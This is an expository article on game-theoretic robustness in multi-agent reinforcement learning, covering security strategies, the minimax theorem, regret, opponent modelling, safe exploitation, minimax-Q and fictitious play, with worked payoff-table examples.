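# Training agents against zero-sum and imagined opponents to make them robust to others' behaviour

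## Worst-case guarantees and the imagined opponent

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent learns a *policy*, which is a (possibly random) rule for choosing an action in each situation. The reward a policy earns depends on what the other agents do, so each agent learns to act with the particular partners or rivals it met in training. Its reward can fall sharply when it meets different ones.

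Researchers often supply those partners or rivals through *self-play*, in which an agent trains against current or past copies of itself. Copies from one training run share a history and can settle on habits that agents from other runs haven't learned. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) gives a simple example in which Alice and Bob must pick the same card without talking. If they train together, they will settle on a card, and any card will do. If Alice plays with a Bob from another run, neither can know which card the other learned to pick. Pairing agents from separate runs to see whether they can work together is called *cross-play*. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) subtract the average cross-play score from the average self-play score and treat a large gap as a sign of arbitrary conventions.

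*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports how self-play agents scored in Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, with partners from their own training run and from another. On one kitchen layout, the score fell from 172 with the partner from the same run to 36 with a partner from a different run. On another layout, it fell from 145 to −81.

Not every agent fails like this. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) found that agents on a small map of a laser-tag game lost 34.2% of their reward with a partner from an identical but separate run. Agents in two other games had no such loss, presumably because those games required no coordination. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), self-play driving agents did about as well with partners from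 other runs as with their own. In one case in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025), a standard algorithm coped with new teammates about as well as a method that rotates teammates during training.

How far scores fall also depends on the learner. Chirra and colleagues had language models write policies as program code and revise them using only self-play feedback. On the layout where ordinary self-play agents fell from 172 to 36, policies by Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 200 to 196. On another layout, policies by Claude Opus 5 fell from 209 to 120. The danger is greatest where several habits would work equally well and the right action depends on which one the others have.

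One remedy is to stop predicting how others will behave and instead train the agent against an opponent, real or imagined, whose only aim is to lower the agent's reward. A policy that does well against that opponent should do at least as well against any less hostile one. The idea is much older than machine learning, and understanding its limits takes some game theory.

### Games, policies and equilibria

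A game consists of players, the policies available to each player, and a payoff for each player that depends on everyone's choices. In reinforcement learning, the payoff is the agent's expected total reward. Machine-learning researchers say "policy" where game theorists mostly say "strategy", but a few standard terms below use "strategy".

A *best response* is a policy that earns the most against given policies of the other players. A set of policies is a *Nash equilibrium* if each player's policy is a best response to the rest, so that no player gains by changing its own policy alone. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) proved that every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may randomise. Because equilibrium is a property of the whole set of policies, it does not by itself guarantee a player anything if the others use different policies.

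In a *zero-sum game*, one side's gain always equals the other side's loss. In a *general-sum game*, the players' interests may be opposed, shared or mixed. The cooks in Overcooked, for example, have the same interests, while drivers at a junction share some interests and conflict on others.

Most tasks in reinforcement learning take many steps, and the standard model for them is the *Markov game*. In *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024) use a version in which all agents observe the current state and act at the same time. Their joint action sets each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state, and this repeats for a fixed number of steps. A policy gives the probability of each action for every state and step. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Securing Equal Share* that such a game can be represented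 as a single table of payoffs by treating each complete policy as one option. The table is usually far too large to write down, but theorems about finite tables still apply.

### The minimax theorem

Take a zero-sum game with two players, each with finitely many options. Write the first player's payoffs as a matrix A, with a row for each of that player's options and a column for each of the opponent's. The row player picks a list of probabilities p over the rows and the column player a list q over the columns. The row player's expected payoff is then p′Aq: every entry of the matrix, weighted by the probability that its row and column come up together. In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem:

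max over p of min over q of p′Aq = min over q of max over p of p′Aq

On the left, the row player commits to p first, and the column player, knowing p, chooses the reply that is worst for the row player. On the right, the column player commits first. The left side can never exceed the right, because the row player does at least as well by replying second. The two sides are in fact equal, which is much less obvious, and the number they share is called the *value* of the game. Émile Borel, who had worked on such games before von Neumann, suspected that the equality might fail even when players randomise, as Raghavan recounts in *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*.

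A small game makes this concrete. The entries are the row player's payoffs.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −2 | 1 |

Without randomising, the highest payoff the row player can guarantee is −1, by playing row 1, and the lowest cap the column player can enforce on that payoff is 1, by playing column 2. Randomising closes the gap between these two values.

Suppose the row player picks row 1 with probability p. Against column 1 this earns 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 on average, and against column 2 it earns −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p. The first payoff rises with p and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal. Setting 5p − 2 = 1 − 2p gives p = 3/7. The average payoff is then 1/7 against either column, and so against any mixture of the columns. By the same method, the column player should pick column 1 with probability 2/7, which holds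 the row player to an average of 1/7 whatever the row player does. This equals the amount the row player can guarantee, as the theorem requires.

An agent's *security value*, here 1/7, is the highest average payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. A policy that guarantees this value is a *security strategy*. The row player may still lose 2 in any single round.

The *exploitability* of a policy is how much it loses, relative to the value of the game, against the opponent best suited to beat it. For four of the row player's policies the figures are:

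| Probability of row 1 | Against column 1 | Against column 2 | Worst case | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 8/7 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/7 |
| 3/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 0 |
| 0 | −2 | 1 | −2 | 15/7 |

A strategy with zero exploitability can still earn little. Against a rival who always picks column 1, the security strategy earns 1/7 a round, while row 1 would earn 3. Ge and colleagues point out that in any two-player zero-sum game, no opponent can exploit an equilibrium policy, but the policy does not necessarily profit from an opponent's mistakes.

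### Treating others as if they were hostile

In a two-player zero-sum game, the opponent wants to minimise the agent's payoff. This section covers methods that keep that assumption even when it is doubtful or plainly false. The designer ignores the other players' payoffs and imagines a single opponent who controls all of them and always picks what hurts the agent most. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest minimum payoff over some set of behaviours the others might show.

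The guarantee holds because the agent's minimum payoff over a set of behaviours is never larger than its payoff against any one of them. So if the real other agents behave in any way the set contains, the agent gets at least that minimum whatever their motives, even if they are friendly, indifferent or incompetent.

A general-sum example shows how odd the assumption can be. Watson (2021), in *Nash, John Forbes (1928–2015)*, uses this game, with player 1 choosing the row and player 1's payoff written first:

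| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 6, 5 |
| B | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 4, 0 |
| C | 3, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |

Player 1's security strategy is C, which guarantees 2. Row A could bring 6, and A with Z is a Nash equilibrium that gives both players a higher payoff than any other outcome in the table. A planner who expects the worst rejects A because player 2 might answer with Y and leave player 1 with 1. But that answer would cut player 2's own payoff from 5 to 2, a loss that the imagined opponent ignores and a real player 2 would very likely avoid. Watson concludes that security strategies are a poor theory of how people behave outside zero-sum games. This is a fair objection to using them as predictions, but the guarantee of 2 holds whatever player 2 does.

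Mutual caution can also leave everyone stuck. Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, describe an autonomous car approaching a father and daughter who want to cross the road. The car can maintain its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. "Maintain speed, wait" is a Nash equilibrium, but if the family steps out anyway, the car's payoff is −50 and the family's −100. The security strategies are for the car to stop and the family to wait, so nobody moves. If the car slowed down while the family waited, both would be far safer than at full speed for a small loss in performance, but that outcome is neither a Nash equilibrium nor the result of the security strategies.

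The guarantee therefore depends on which behaviours the designer puts in the set. In the earlier two-by-two game, if the row player is sure that the column player picks column 1 at least half the time, always playing row 1 guarantees an average of 1, seven times the earlier figure. But if that belief is wrong and the column player always picks column 2, the row player loses 1 every round, because the guarantee covers only behaviours in the set. It also doesn't cover actions that the designers left out of the model or changes in the rules of the environment. Researchers later studied adversaries with limited power to find sensible sets between a single expected behaviour and all possible behaviours.

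A zero-sum game offers less protection when it has more than two players. Ge and colleagues illustrate this with a three-player vote in which each player picks 0 or 1. If all three agree, each scores 0. Otherwise, the two in the majority score 1/2 each and the third player scores −1. Everyone playing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, and so is everyone playing 1. An agent that learned to play 0 therefore loses 1 every time it meets two opponents that learned to play 1. Self-play from scratch cannot fix this, because the training does not depend on which equilibrium the agent's future opponents will follow.

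The best an agent can guarantee in this vote is −1/2, by tossing a fair coin. If the other two committed first instead, each randomising independently, the agent could always find a reply worth at least 0. The equality in von Neumann's theorem therefore fails here, because the order of commitment matters. The equality holds again if the other two can share a coin toss that the agent cannot see, because they can then vote together at random and hold the agent to −1/2 whatever it does. Imagining a single opponent who controls both of them assumes they can coordinate this way, whether or not the real players can.

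### Three meanings of "fictitious"

Papers also call the imagined opponent a "fictitious adversary", which invites confusion, because game theory had already used the adjective for two other things.

The oldest example is the fictitious player in von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). As Watson describes it, they extended their theory of zero-sum games to other games by adding a player whose payoff is the negative of everyone else's total. When Watson's two players earn 6 and 5, the extra player gets −11 and the game sums to zero. The extra player has only one option, so it cannot act against the others. *Conservation Law of Utility and Equilibria in Non-Zero Sum Games* (2010) uses much the same construction and calls it the "passive player". Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory also allows binding agreements, so it predicts that two players will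 join forces and maximise their combined payoff, which is nearly the opposite of planning for an enemy.

*Fictitious play* is a learning rule in which each player best-responds to the other's average past play. George W. Brown described it in a 1949 RAND Corporation report and published it in 1951. Suppose that in the two-by-two game the column player has picked column 1 once and column 2 twice. Row 1 would have averaged 1/3 against those choices and row 2 would have averaged 0, so the row player picks row 1 next. Berger (2007) notes in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown had the players update in turn, whereas modern authors usually have them update simultaneously. In either version the opponent is an ordinary player pursuing its own payoff, and in zero-sum games the players' average play approaches equilibrium, as Robinson proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951).

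Unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's extra player, the imagined adversary makes choices, and it makes them to lower one agent's reward. It can be a second neural network that learns alongside the agent, or just a "min" in the formula that the agent maximises. Shi and colleagues use "fictitious" in a closely related sense in their term "fictitious uncertainty sets". These are ranges of possible shifts in how the game unfolds, centred on what the other agents' policies would normally produce, and each agent prepares for the worst shift in its range. The meanings can also overlap, since a researcher can use fictitious play to compute a policy against an imagined adversary.

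## Deciding whether to prepare for the worst case

A designer who trains an agent against an imagined enemy has chosen to maximise the payoff the agent can guarantee. Other reasonable targets are to maximise its average payoff given a belief about the others, to keep its largest possible regret small, or to exploit a model of the others while capping what it loses if the model is wrong. These targets can call for quite different behaviour in the same game, so the designer has to choose between them before choosing an algorithm.

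### A stag hunt

Two hunters each choose between stag and hare without talking. Catching a stag takes both of them and brings each 4. Either can catch a hare alone, which is worth 2. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hare | 2 | 2 |

Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare.

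Suppose the agent hunts stag with probability p. On average it earns 2 + 2p if the partner hunts stag and 2 − 2p if the partner hunts hare. The worst case is therefore 2 − 2p, which is highest when p = 0, so the security strategy is to hunt hare every time, for a guaranteed 2. But an agent that always hunts hare never earns more than 2, even with the most reliable partner. The strategy also protects against behaviour that is odd in this game, since a partner who expected the agent to hunt stag would give up 2 of its own payoff by hunting hare.

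An agent that maximises expected payoff needs a belief about what its partner will do. If it thinks the partner hunts stag with probability q, stag is worth 4q and hare is worth 2, so stag is better once q is above 1/2. For a single hunt, only the average of the belief matters. The best response is the same whether the partner decides by tossing a coin or is a stranger from a village where half the people always hunt stag and the rest always hunt hare. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) uses this fact in an exact algorithm that updates a belief about the opponents' policies, takes its average, and plays a best response to that average. In the simplest case, the agent starts by treating every q as equally likely. After it sees the partner hunt stag s times in n hunts, its average belief is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If the partner hunts stag the first time, the average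 rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and the agent hunts stag next.

*Regret* is the gap between what an agent earned and the most it could have earned against the same others. Hunting hare beside a stag hunter gives a regret of 2, and so does hunting stag beside a hare hunter. If the agent hunts stag with probability p, its average regret is 2 − 2p beside a stag hunter and 2p beside a hare hunter. The larger of the two is smallest at p = 1/2, where both equal 1.

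| Probability of stag | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The coin toss guarantees an average of only 1, half the security value, and the regret on any one hunt can still be 2. If two coin-tossing agents meet, they average 2 each, the same as if they had both hunted hare.

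Minimising the largest regret is itself a zero-sum game, against an opponent whose payoff is the agent's regret. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) treats the choice between two treatments as such a game, played between a policymaker and "nature". The opponent gains nothing by making the agent's position hopeless, because the agent has no regret when no choice would have helped. Researchers later used this property to train partners that are difficult but don't sabotage the agent.

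Regret is awkward because adding an option the agent never uses can change the answer. Suppose the agent could also hunt bear, for 6 if the partner hunts stag and −10 if the partner hunts hare. The best possible payoff beside a stag hunter is now 6, so the regret there is 4 for hare and 2 for stag. The smallest achievable maximum regret becomes 2, and the agent reaches it by always hunting stag instead of tossing a coin, even though it never hunts bear. The security strategy is still to hunt hare.

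In *Bridging Utility Maximization and Regret Minimization*, Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2014) use regret only as a second step. A player first discards every option that is inferior whatever the others do, then uses regret to choose if several options are left. Neither stag nor hare is discarded in this game, so the player would use regret to choose between them.

### The price of safety in a contest

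The stag hunt is perhaps an unfair test of preparing for the worst case, since the hunters want the same thing. But playing safe can also score far lower than the best reply when the players' interests conflict. Over 100 rounds of the two-by-two game from the previous section, the security strategy collects about 14 points against an opponent who always picks column 1, while the best reply collects 300.

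Rock-paper-scissors shows the same thing with real programs. The equilibrium policy picks each move at random, so on average it breaks even against any opponent. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, reran the first international programming competition for the game, in which 24 programs tried to model their opponents and one played at random. The random player placed 20th of 25 because it only broke even on average against the weak players that the leaders were beating.

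Davis (2015) objects more broadly that exploitability doesn't account for how likely the worst case is. In poker research, a policy's exploitability is often a poor predictor of how well the policy does against a range of opponents.

### The Bayesian objection

If real opponents have aims of their own, the agent could work out what they are likely to do and plan for that. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) make this argument about security problems in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. A fraudster who learns that one huge transfer attracts attention will try several small ones. A defender could predict this by knowing that the fraudster wants money and doesn't want to be caught, but a defender who prepares for the most damaging attack imaginable ignores it.

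Adversarial risk analysis is an alternative to standard game theory as well as to worst-case planning. Standard game theory assumes that the players know each other's payoffs, know that they know them, and so on, which is hard to believe when adversaries hide what they can. Adversarial risk analysis advises only one side. That side models what the opponent wants and knows, uses the model to assign probabilities to the opponent's actions, and then maximises its own expected payoff.

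Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2019), in *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a learning rule. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a, b) of its total future reward when it takes action a in state s and the opponent takes action b. After each step it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a, b) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, b) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of E Q(s′, a′, b′) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, α is the learning rate, and γ discounts later rewards. The expectation E averages over what the agent believes the opponent will do next. A worst-case learner would replace it with a minimum over b′. The agent can form its belief by counting the opponent's past actions, or by assuming that the opponent reasons about the agent to a certain depth. It can also weigh several such models against each other.

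But an opponent can exploit an agent whose model is wrong, and can sometimes make it wrong on purpose. In the earlier two-by-two game, a row player that best-responds to how often the opponent has picked column 1 so far plays row 1 when that share is above 2/7 and row 2 when it is below. An opponent who knows this picks column 2 whenever row 1 is coming and column 1 whenever row 2 is coming, so the row player loses 1 or 2 in every round. The share settles near 2/7, which makes the average loss 9/7 a round, when the row player could have guaranteed a gain of 1/7. Gallego and colleagues' agents keep revising their beliefs, which helps them correct honest mistakes sooner, but the row player in this example also keeps revising its beliefs and is still exploited.

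A policy trained to beat a model of one opponent can lose to others, even if they aren't trying to exploit it. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, tested this in two-player limit Texas Hold'em. They watched seven poker programs play, typically for five million hands each, modelled each one from the frequencies of its actions, and computed a best response to the model. They scored matches in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which folding every hand loses 750. The policy built to beat A60, a weak program, won 2,170 from it, while a near-equilibrium program won only 93. But the same policy lost to all seven other programs in the test, by between 305 and 701. Every policy built to beat another program lost even to A60.

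A more sophisticated model of the opponent doesn't remove the problem. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) studies opponents who favour better actions but still make mistakes, a common description of people. Policies fitted fully to such an opponent were highly exploitable. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, writes that opponent modelling has had quite limited success so far in games with hidden information.

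A Bayesian can answer by starting from a cautious belief. In *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, Shen and How (2022) begin by assuming that the opponent plays an equilibrium policy, then update that estimate from experience. This is sensible, but a cautious starting belief alone does not make the agent safe. In the two-by-two game, an opponent at equilibrium picks column 1 with probability 2/7, and against that opponent every policy of the row player earns 1/7. As soon as the estimate rises above 2/7, the best response is to play row 1 every time, which has an exploitability of 8/7. Shen and How reduce this risk by training a group of policies for each side and penalising an opponent model that differs from its group. But a designer who wants a firm limit on the loss has to constrain the agent's own policy.

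### Exploiting a model with a limit on the loss

McCracken and Bowling call a policy *ε-safe* if its average payoff never falls more than ε below the security value, whatever the opponent does. The agent then picks the ε-safe policy that does best against its model of the opponent. In the two-by-two game, an allowance of ε lets the row player raise the probability of row 1 from 3/7 to 3/7 + ε/2. This lowers its average payoff by ε if the opponent picks column 2 and raises it by 5ε/2 if the opponent picks column 1. With ε = 2/7, the row player averages 6/7 against column 1 and −1/7 against column 2.

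Searching through all ε-safe policies is impractical in a large game. Johanson and colleagues avoid this search with the *restricted Nash response*. They change the game so that the opponent must follow the model with probability w and may do anything otherwise, then solve for an equilibrium of the changed game. The agent's policy in this equilibrium is an equilibrium policy for the original game when w = 0 and a best response to the model when w = 1.

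They prove that for any w above 0, the restricted Nash response is the best reply to the model among policies that are at least as safe as it is. Let ε be the exploitability of the restricted Nash response. In the changed game, the free part of the opponent's play harms the agent as much as possible, so the agent earns exactly ε less than the game's value against it. Any other ε-safe policy would earn at least as much against that free play. If it also did better against the model, it would do better in the changed game overall, and the restricted Nash response would not have been a best response.

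In a small game, the response can change abruptly as w changes. If the model in the two-by-two game is "always column 1", the response stays at 3/7 for every w below 2/7, then jumps to playing row 1 every time. In poker the change was gradual, and giving up a little of the winnings against the modelled program removed most of the exploitability.

For the main test, Johanson and colleagues chose w so that each policy's exploitability was close to 100. The policy aimed at A60 now won 582 from it instead of 2,170, and its results against the other programs ranged from a loss of 45 to a gain of 63. It averaged 78 over all eight opponents, compared with 56 for the near-equilibrium program. Nearly all of that 78 came from A60, and without A60 the averages are about 7 for the restricted response and 51 for the near-equilibrium program. The method therefore limited the losses from a wrong guess about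 the opponent, but large gains still depended on guessing correctly.

Restricted responses did better than plain best responses when the guess about the opponent was nearly right. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, were close relatives. A plain best response to S1399 won 75 from S1239, compared with 106 for the plain best response to S1239 itself. The corresponding figures for restricted responses were 105 and 111. Johanson and colleagues also built a player that switched between four counter-policies according to how well each was doing. Against two programs from outside the training set, this player won more than the near-equilibrium program when its counter-policies were restricted responses, but did poorly when they were plain best responses.

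When the same players meet repeatedly, the allowance can change from round to round. After each round, McCracken and Bowling's rule raises ε by the amount by which the agent's expected winnings exceeded the security value, or lowers it by any shortfall, and then adds a small extra amount that shrinks over time. In their rock-paper-scissors tests this extra was 1/t in round t, so over 1,000 rounds even a perfect opponent could put the agent only about 7.5 points behind on average. When they applied the rule to each of the 24 modelling programs, fifteen improved significantly and none got significantly worse.

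The strictest version allows no shortfall at all. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) worked out when an agent can exploit an opponent and still be sure of the game's full value. They had earlier conjectured that no algorithm could do this, according to Jeary and Turrini (2023) in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*. It is possible when the opponent gives *gifts*, meaning play that is not a best response to some equilibrium policy of the agent. For example, a poker player who folds an unbeatable hand gives a gift, and the agent can then risk what it has gained.

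But some games have no gifts. In the two-by-two game, the security strategy earns 1/7 against either column, so neither column counts as a mistake. An agent that must guarantee the full value therefore has to keep playing the 3/7 mix, even after its opponent has played column 1 a thousand times in a row.

This changes if the row player starts with a total budget of 0.01 and can risk whatever it has left, plus whatever it has won in expectation. Against an opponent who keeps picking column 1, each round multiplies the budget by 3.5, and by the fifth round it is large enough for the row player to choose row 1 every time. If the opponent then turns hostile, the row player can lose its winnings, but on average it never ends more than 0.01 below the guaranteed total.

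*Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to partners. Complete safety rules out cooperation in games like the stag hunt, but an agent that starts with a little "risk capital" can reach nearly full cooperation over a long interaction. In the stag hunt above, risk capital of k allows the agent to hunt stag with probability k/2. If the partner always hunts stag, the agent's risk capital doubles with each hunt, so an agent that starts with 0.01 can hunt stag every time from the ninth hunt on.

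This requires a partner who is already willing to cooperate or becomes willing. Two agents that start at 0.01 under this simple rule will almost certainly both hunt hare the first time. Each then loses its budget and hunts hare from then on.

In large games, an agent may be unable to guarantee itself the security value. Jeary and Turrini replace it with the worst-case payoff of the approximate equilibrium policy the agent already has, a weaker guarantee but one the agent can meet. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) also starts from an existing policy, and applies its payoff floor even to moves the agent makes only to learn about the opponent. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) has the agent compute the exact worst-case loss of each candidate policy before using it, which is feasible only in games small enough to solve.

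### Three or more players

All these limits rely on having a single opponent. *Student of Games* (2021) points out that equilibria in two-player zero-sum games are interchangeable. If the agent and its opponent learned their halves of different equilibria, the two policies still form an equilibrium, so the agent doesn't need to know which one its opponent learned. Equilibria are not interchangeable in the three-player vote from the previous section.

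The payoff the agent should expect in that vote depends on whether the other two players coordinate using a coin flip it cannot see. Preparing for −1/2 makes sense if they do, but is too pessimistic if they randomise separately and keep to their policies. In that case, an agent that learns their policies can average at least 0.

In a symmetric zero-sum game, an *equal share* means an average payoff of at least 0. Ge and colleagues find that, in the worst case, an agent can count on an equal share only if its opponents all use the same policy and don't adapt too quickly to the agent. In some games, opponents with different fixed policies can keep the agent's average below 0 even if it knows those policies and the opponents share no source of randomness. No fixed policy is safe against opponents who adapt too quickly. In the vote, for example, two opponents who always act alike can both pick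 whichever number the agent picks less often.

A site that seats players at random from a large pool nearly meets these conditions. Facing n − 1 strangers there is almost the same as facing n − 1 copies of the average player. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the difference in expected payoff is at most 2(n − 2)²/N for a pool of N players. For a four-player game and a pool of 10,000, that is 0.0008. One agent is also unlikely to change how the whole pool plays.

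Ge and colleagues then tested learners against opponents who voted 1 with probability 0.51. Self-play settled on the wrong vote in 42% to 52% of runs, even when it started from a copy of the opponents' policy, and in those runs it lost about 0.01 a round. A learner trained directly against the opponents' policy found the right vote in all 100 runs and gained about 0.01 a round. In a 30-player game designed to mislead self-play, self-play scored −12.67 and direct training scored 1.00. But the directly trained learner would still lose 1 a round against two opponents who voted the other way, while a player who votes by flipping a fair coin never loses more than 1/2 a round on average. With more than two players, the agent may have to give up part of its worst-case guarantee to do well against the people it will actually meet.

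*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) offers a compromise for such games, a generalised restricted Nash response. The designer sets a separate probability that each opponent behaves as modelled, and assumes that the opponent otherwise responds in its own interest.

### What to settle before training

Whether to prepare for the worst case depends first on whether the others' interests oppose the agent's. In a two-player zero-sum game, a competent opponent will try to bring about the worst case, so the agent's security value, the payoff it can guarantee whatever the opponent does, is a sensible minimum to aim for. The designer then has to decide how much to risk in trying to get more. When interests overlap, the worst case may require the others to hurt themselves, as in the stag hunt. With several rivals whose interests oppose the agent's, the designer also has to judge whether they can work together.

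The size of the worst loss matters just as much. Suppose a lone stag hunter risks being gored, so that the 0 in the table becomes −50. Hunting stag now has the higher expected payoff only if the partner hunts stag with probability above 52/54, or about 96%. The policy with the smallest maximum regret hunts stag with probability 1/27 instead of 1/2. All three targets now lead to hunting hare always or almost always. The choice between them matters most when the worst loss is small.

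The last consideration is what the agent knows about the others. In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini use two separate numbers: how confident the agent is in its prediction, and how much it is willing to lose if the prediction is wrong. Data can help with the first. Johanson and colleagues had millions of hands from each program, while an agent that meets a stranger once has no data on them. Someone has to choose the second number however much data there is, because it is a decision about acceptable risk.

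## Solving zero-sum games by learning

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can guarantee its security value by playing an equilibrium policy. If the payoff table is small, a computer can find one with a *linear program*, a calculation that maximises a quantity subject to linear limits. In the earlier two-by-two game, row 1 pays 3 or −1 and row 2 pays −2 or 1. The row player chooses probabilities p₁ and p₂ for the two rows, neither of them negative, and looks for the largest v that satisfies:

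3p₁ − 2p₂ ≥ v

−p₁ + p₂ ≥ v

p₁ + p₂ = 1

Each inequality covers one choice by the opponent. The solution is p₁ = 3/7 and v = 1/7, as before.

Most games are far too large for such a table, and a learner may not know the payoffs in advance. Learning methods avoid both problems by working on one state or one opponent at a time.

### Minimax-Q

Q-learning, a standard algorithm for a single agent, estimates the total future reward for each action in each state. *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) adapted it to two-player zero-sum Markov games. The resulting algorithm, *minimax-Q*, keeps an estimate Q(s, a, o) for every state s, agent action a and opponent action o.

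The estimates for one state form a small payoff table. A linear program gives the agent's best mixture of actions for that table, and the payoff this mixture guarantees is the state's value, V(s). When the game moves from s to s′ and the agent receives reward r, the agent updates one entry:

Q(s, a, o) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, o) + α [ r + γ V(s′) ]

It then solves the table for s again. As before, α is the learning rate and γ discounts later rewards. If the table for s′ were the two-by-two game, with r = 0 and γ = 0.9, the entry would move towards 0.9 × 1/7, or about 0.13.

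Littman tested the algorithm on a simple version of soccer. Two players on a four-by-five grid can each move in four directions or stand still. They choose at the same time, and the game carries out their moves in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the ball goes to the player already there. Carrying the ball into the goal scores a point and resets the board. A defender can block any predictable attacker forever, so an attacker has to randomise its moves to be sure of an opening.

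Littman trained four policies for a million steps each. Two used minimax-Q and two used ordinary Q-learning, which ignores the opponent's action. One policy of each kind trained against a random player, and the other trained against a second learner of the same kind. All four then played the random player and a hand-built program with simple rules for scoring and blocking. Finally, Littman froze each policy and used Q-learning to train a challenger to beat it. The figures are percentages of completed games that each policy won:

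| Learning rule | Training opponent | Against random | Against hand-built | Against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | Random | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q | Minimax-Q | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning | Random | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning | Q-learning | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

The policy with the best results against the first two opponents won no games against its challenger. By luck, it had learned a defence that worked perfectly against the hand-built program. But Q-learning searches for deterministic policies, and in this game every deterministic attack has a perfect defence.

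The minimax-Q policies were much harder to exploit, but they fell short of an optimal policy, which would have won half its games against any challenger. Littman called the better one beatable "but only barely so", which seems too favourable because it lost five games for every three it won. The challengers were also imperfect learners, so a stronger opponent might have won more often.

In principle, a minimax-Q learner should end up with an equally good policy whoever it trains against. The difference between the two policies suggests that a million steps were not enough. Until the learner has trained for long enough, the opponent matters because it affects which states the learner visits. Littman's *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019) acknowledges this as a flaw in the test, since an uncooperative opponent can keep the learner away from much of the game. Littman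 prefers the guarantee of a later algorithm, R-Max, which plays nearly optimally in all but a polynomial number of steps. R-Max assumes the highest possible reward in states the agent has rarely visited, which draws the agent towards them.

Littman could not prove in 1994 that minimax-Q converges, but he later proved it with Csaba Szepesvári. For minimax-Q to converge, as with ordinary Q-learning, the agent has to keep trying every combination of actions in every state and lower its learning rate slowly enough. Trying every combination is realistic on a soccer grid but not in a game with billions of states.

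### Choosing between friend and foe

Minimax-Q treats the other player as an enemy. *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (Littman, 2001) extended it to games where that may be wrong by labelling every other agent a friend or a foe. The learner uses minimax-Q against a foe. With a friend, it sets the value of a state to the highest Q-value of any joint action in that state, which assumes the friend will always do its part to reach the best joint outcome.

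In the stag hunt, the friend rule gives a value of 4, the payoff when both hunt stag, so the agent hunts stag. The foe rule gives the security value of 2, so the agent hunts hare. Experience doesn't correct a wrong label. A friend learner that has seen what two stag hunters earn will keep hunting stag beside a partner who always hunts hare, because its update doesn't depend on how often the partner hunts hare.

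Friend learners can fail to coordinate even when the friend label is correct. Bab and Brafman (2008), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games*, point out that the original rule can't choose among several equally good joint actions. Two friend learners can therefore agree on every value and still pick different cards, like Alice and the Bob from another training run. Bab and Brafman fixed this by giving the agents a shared order of preference over joint actions, but a stranger wouldn't know that order.

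### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, each player best-responds to the other's average past play, so neither has to solve a linear program. The table shows the first 25 rounds of the two-by-two game when both players start with their first option and then update at the same time. The last column gives the payoff the row player could guarantee by using its average play up to that round as its policy.

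| Rounds | Row player picks | Column player picks | Share of row 1 so far | Share of column 1 so far | Guaranteed by row player's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Row 1 | Column 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2–4 | Row 1 | Column 2 | 1 | 1/4 | −1 |
| 5–10 | Row 2 | Column 2 | 2/5 | 1/10 | 0 |
| 11–13 | Row 2 | Column 1 | 4/13 | 4/13 | −6/13 |
| 14–16 | Row 1 | Column 1 | 7/16 | 7/16 | 1/8 |
| 17–25 | Row 1 | Column 2 | 16/25 | 7/25 | −7/25 |

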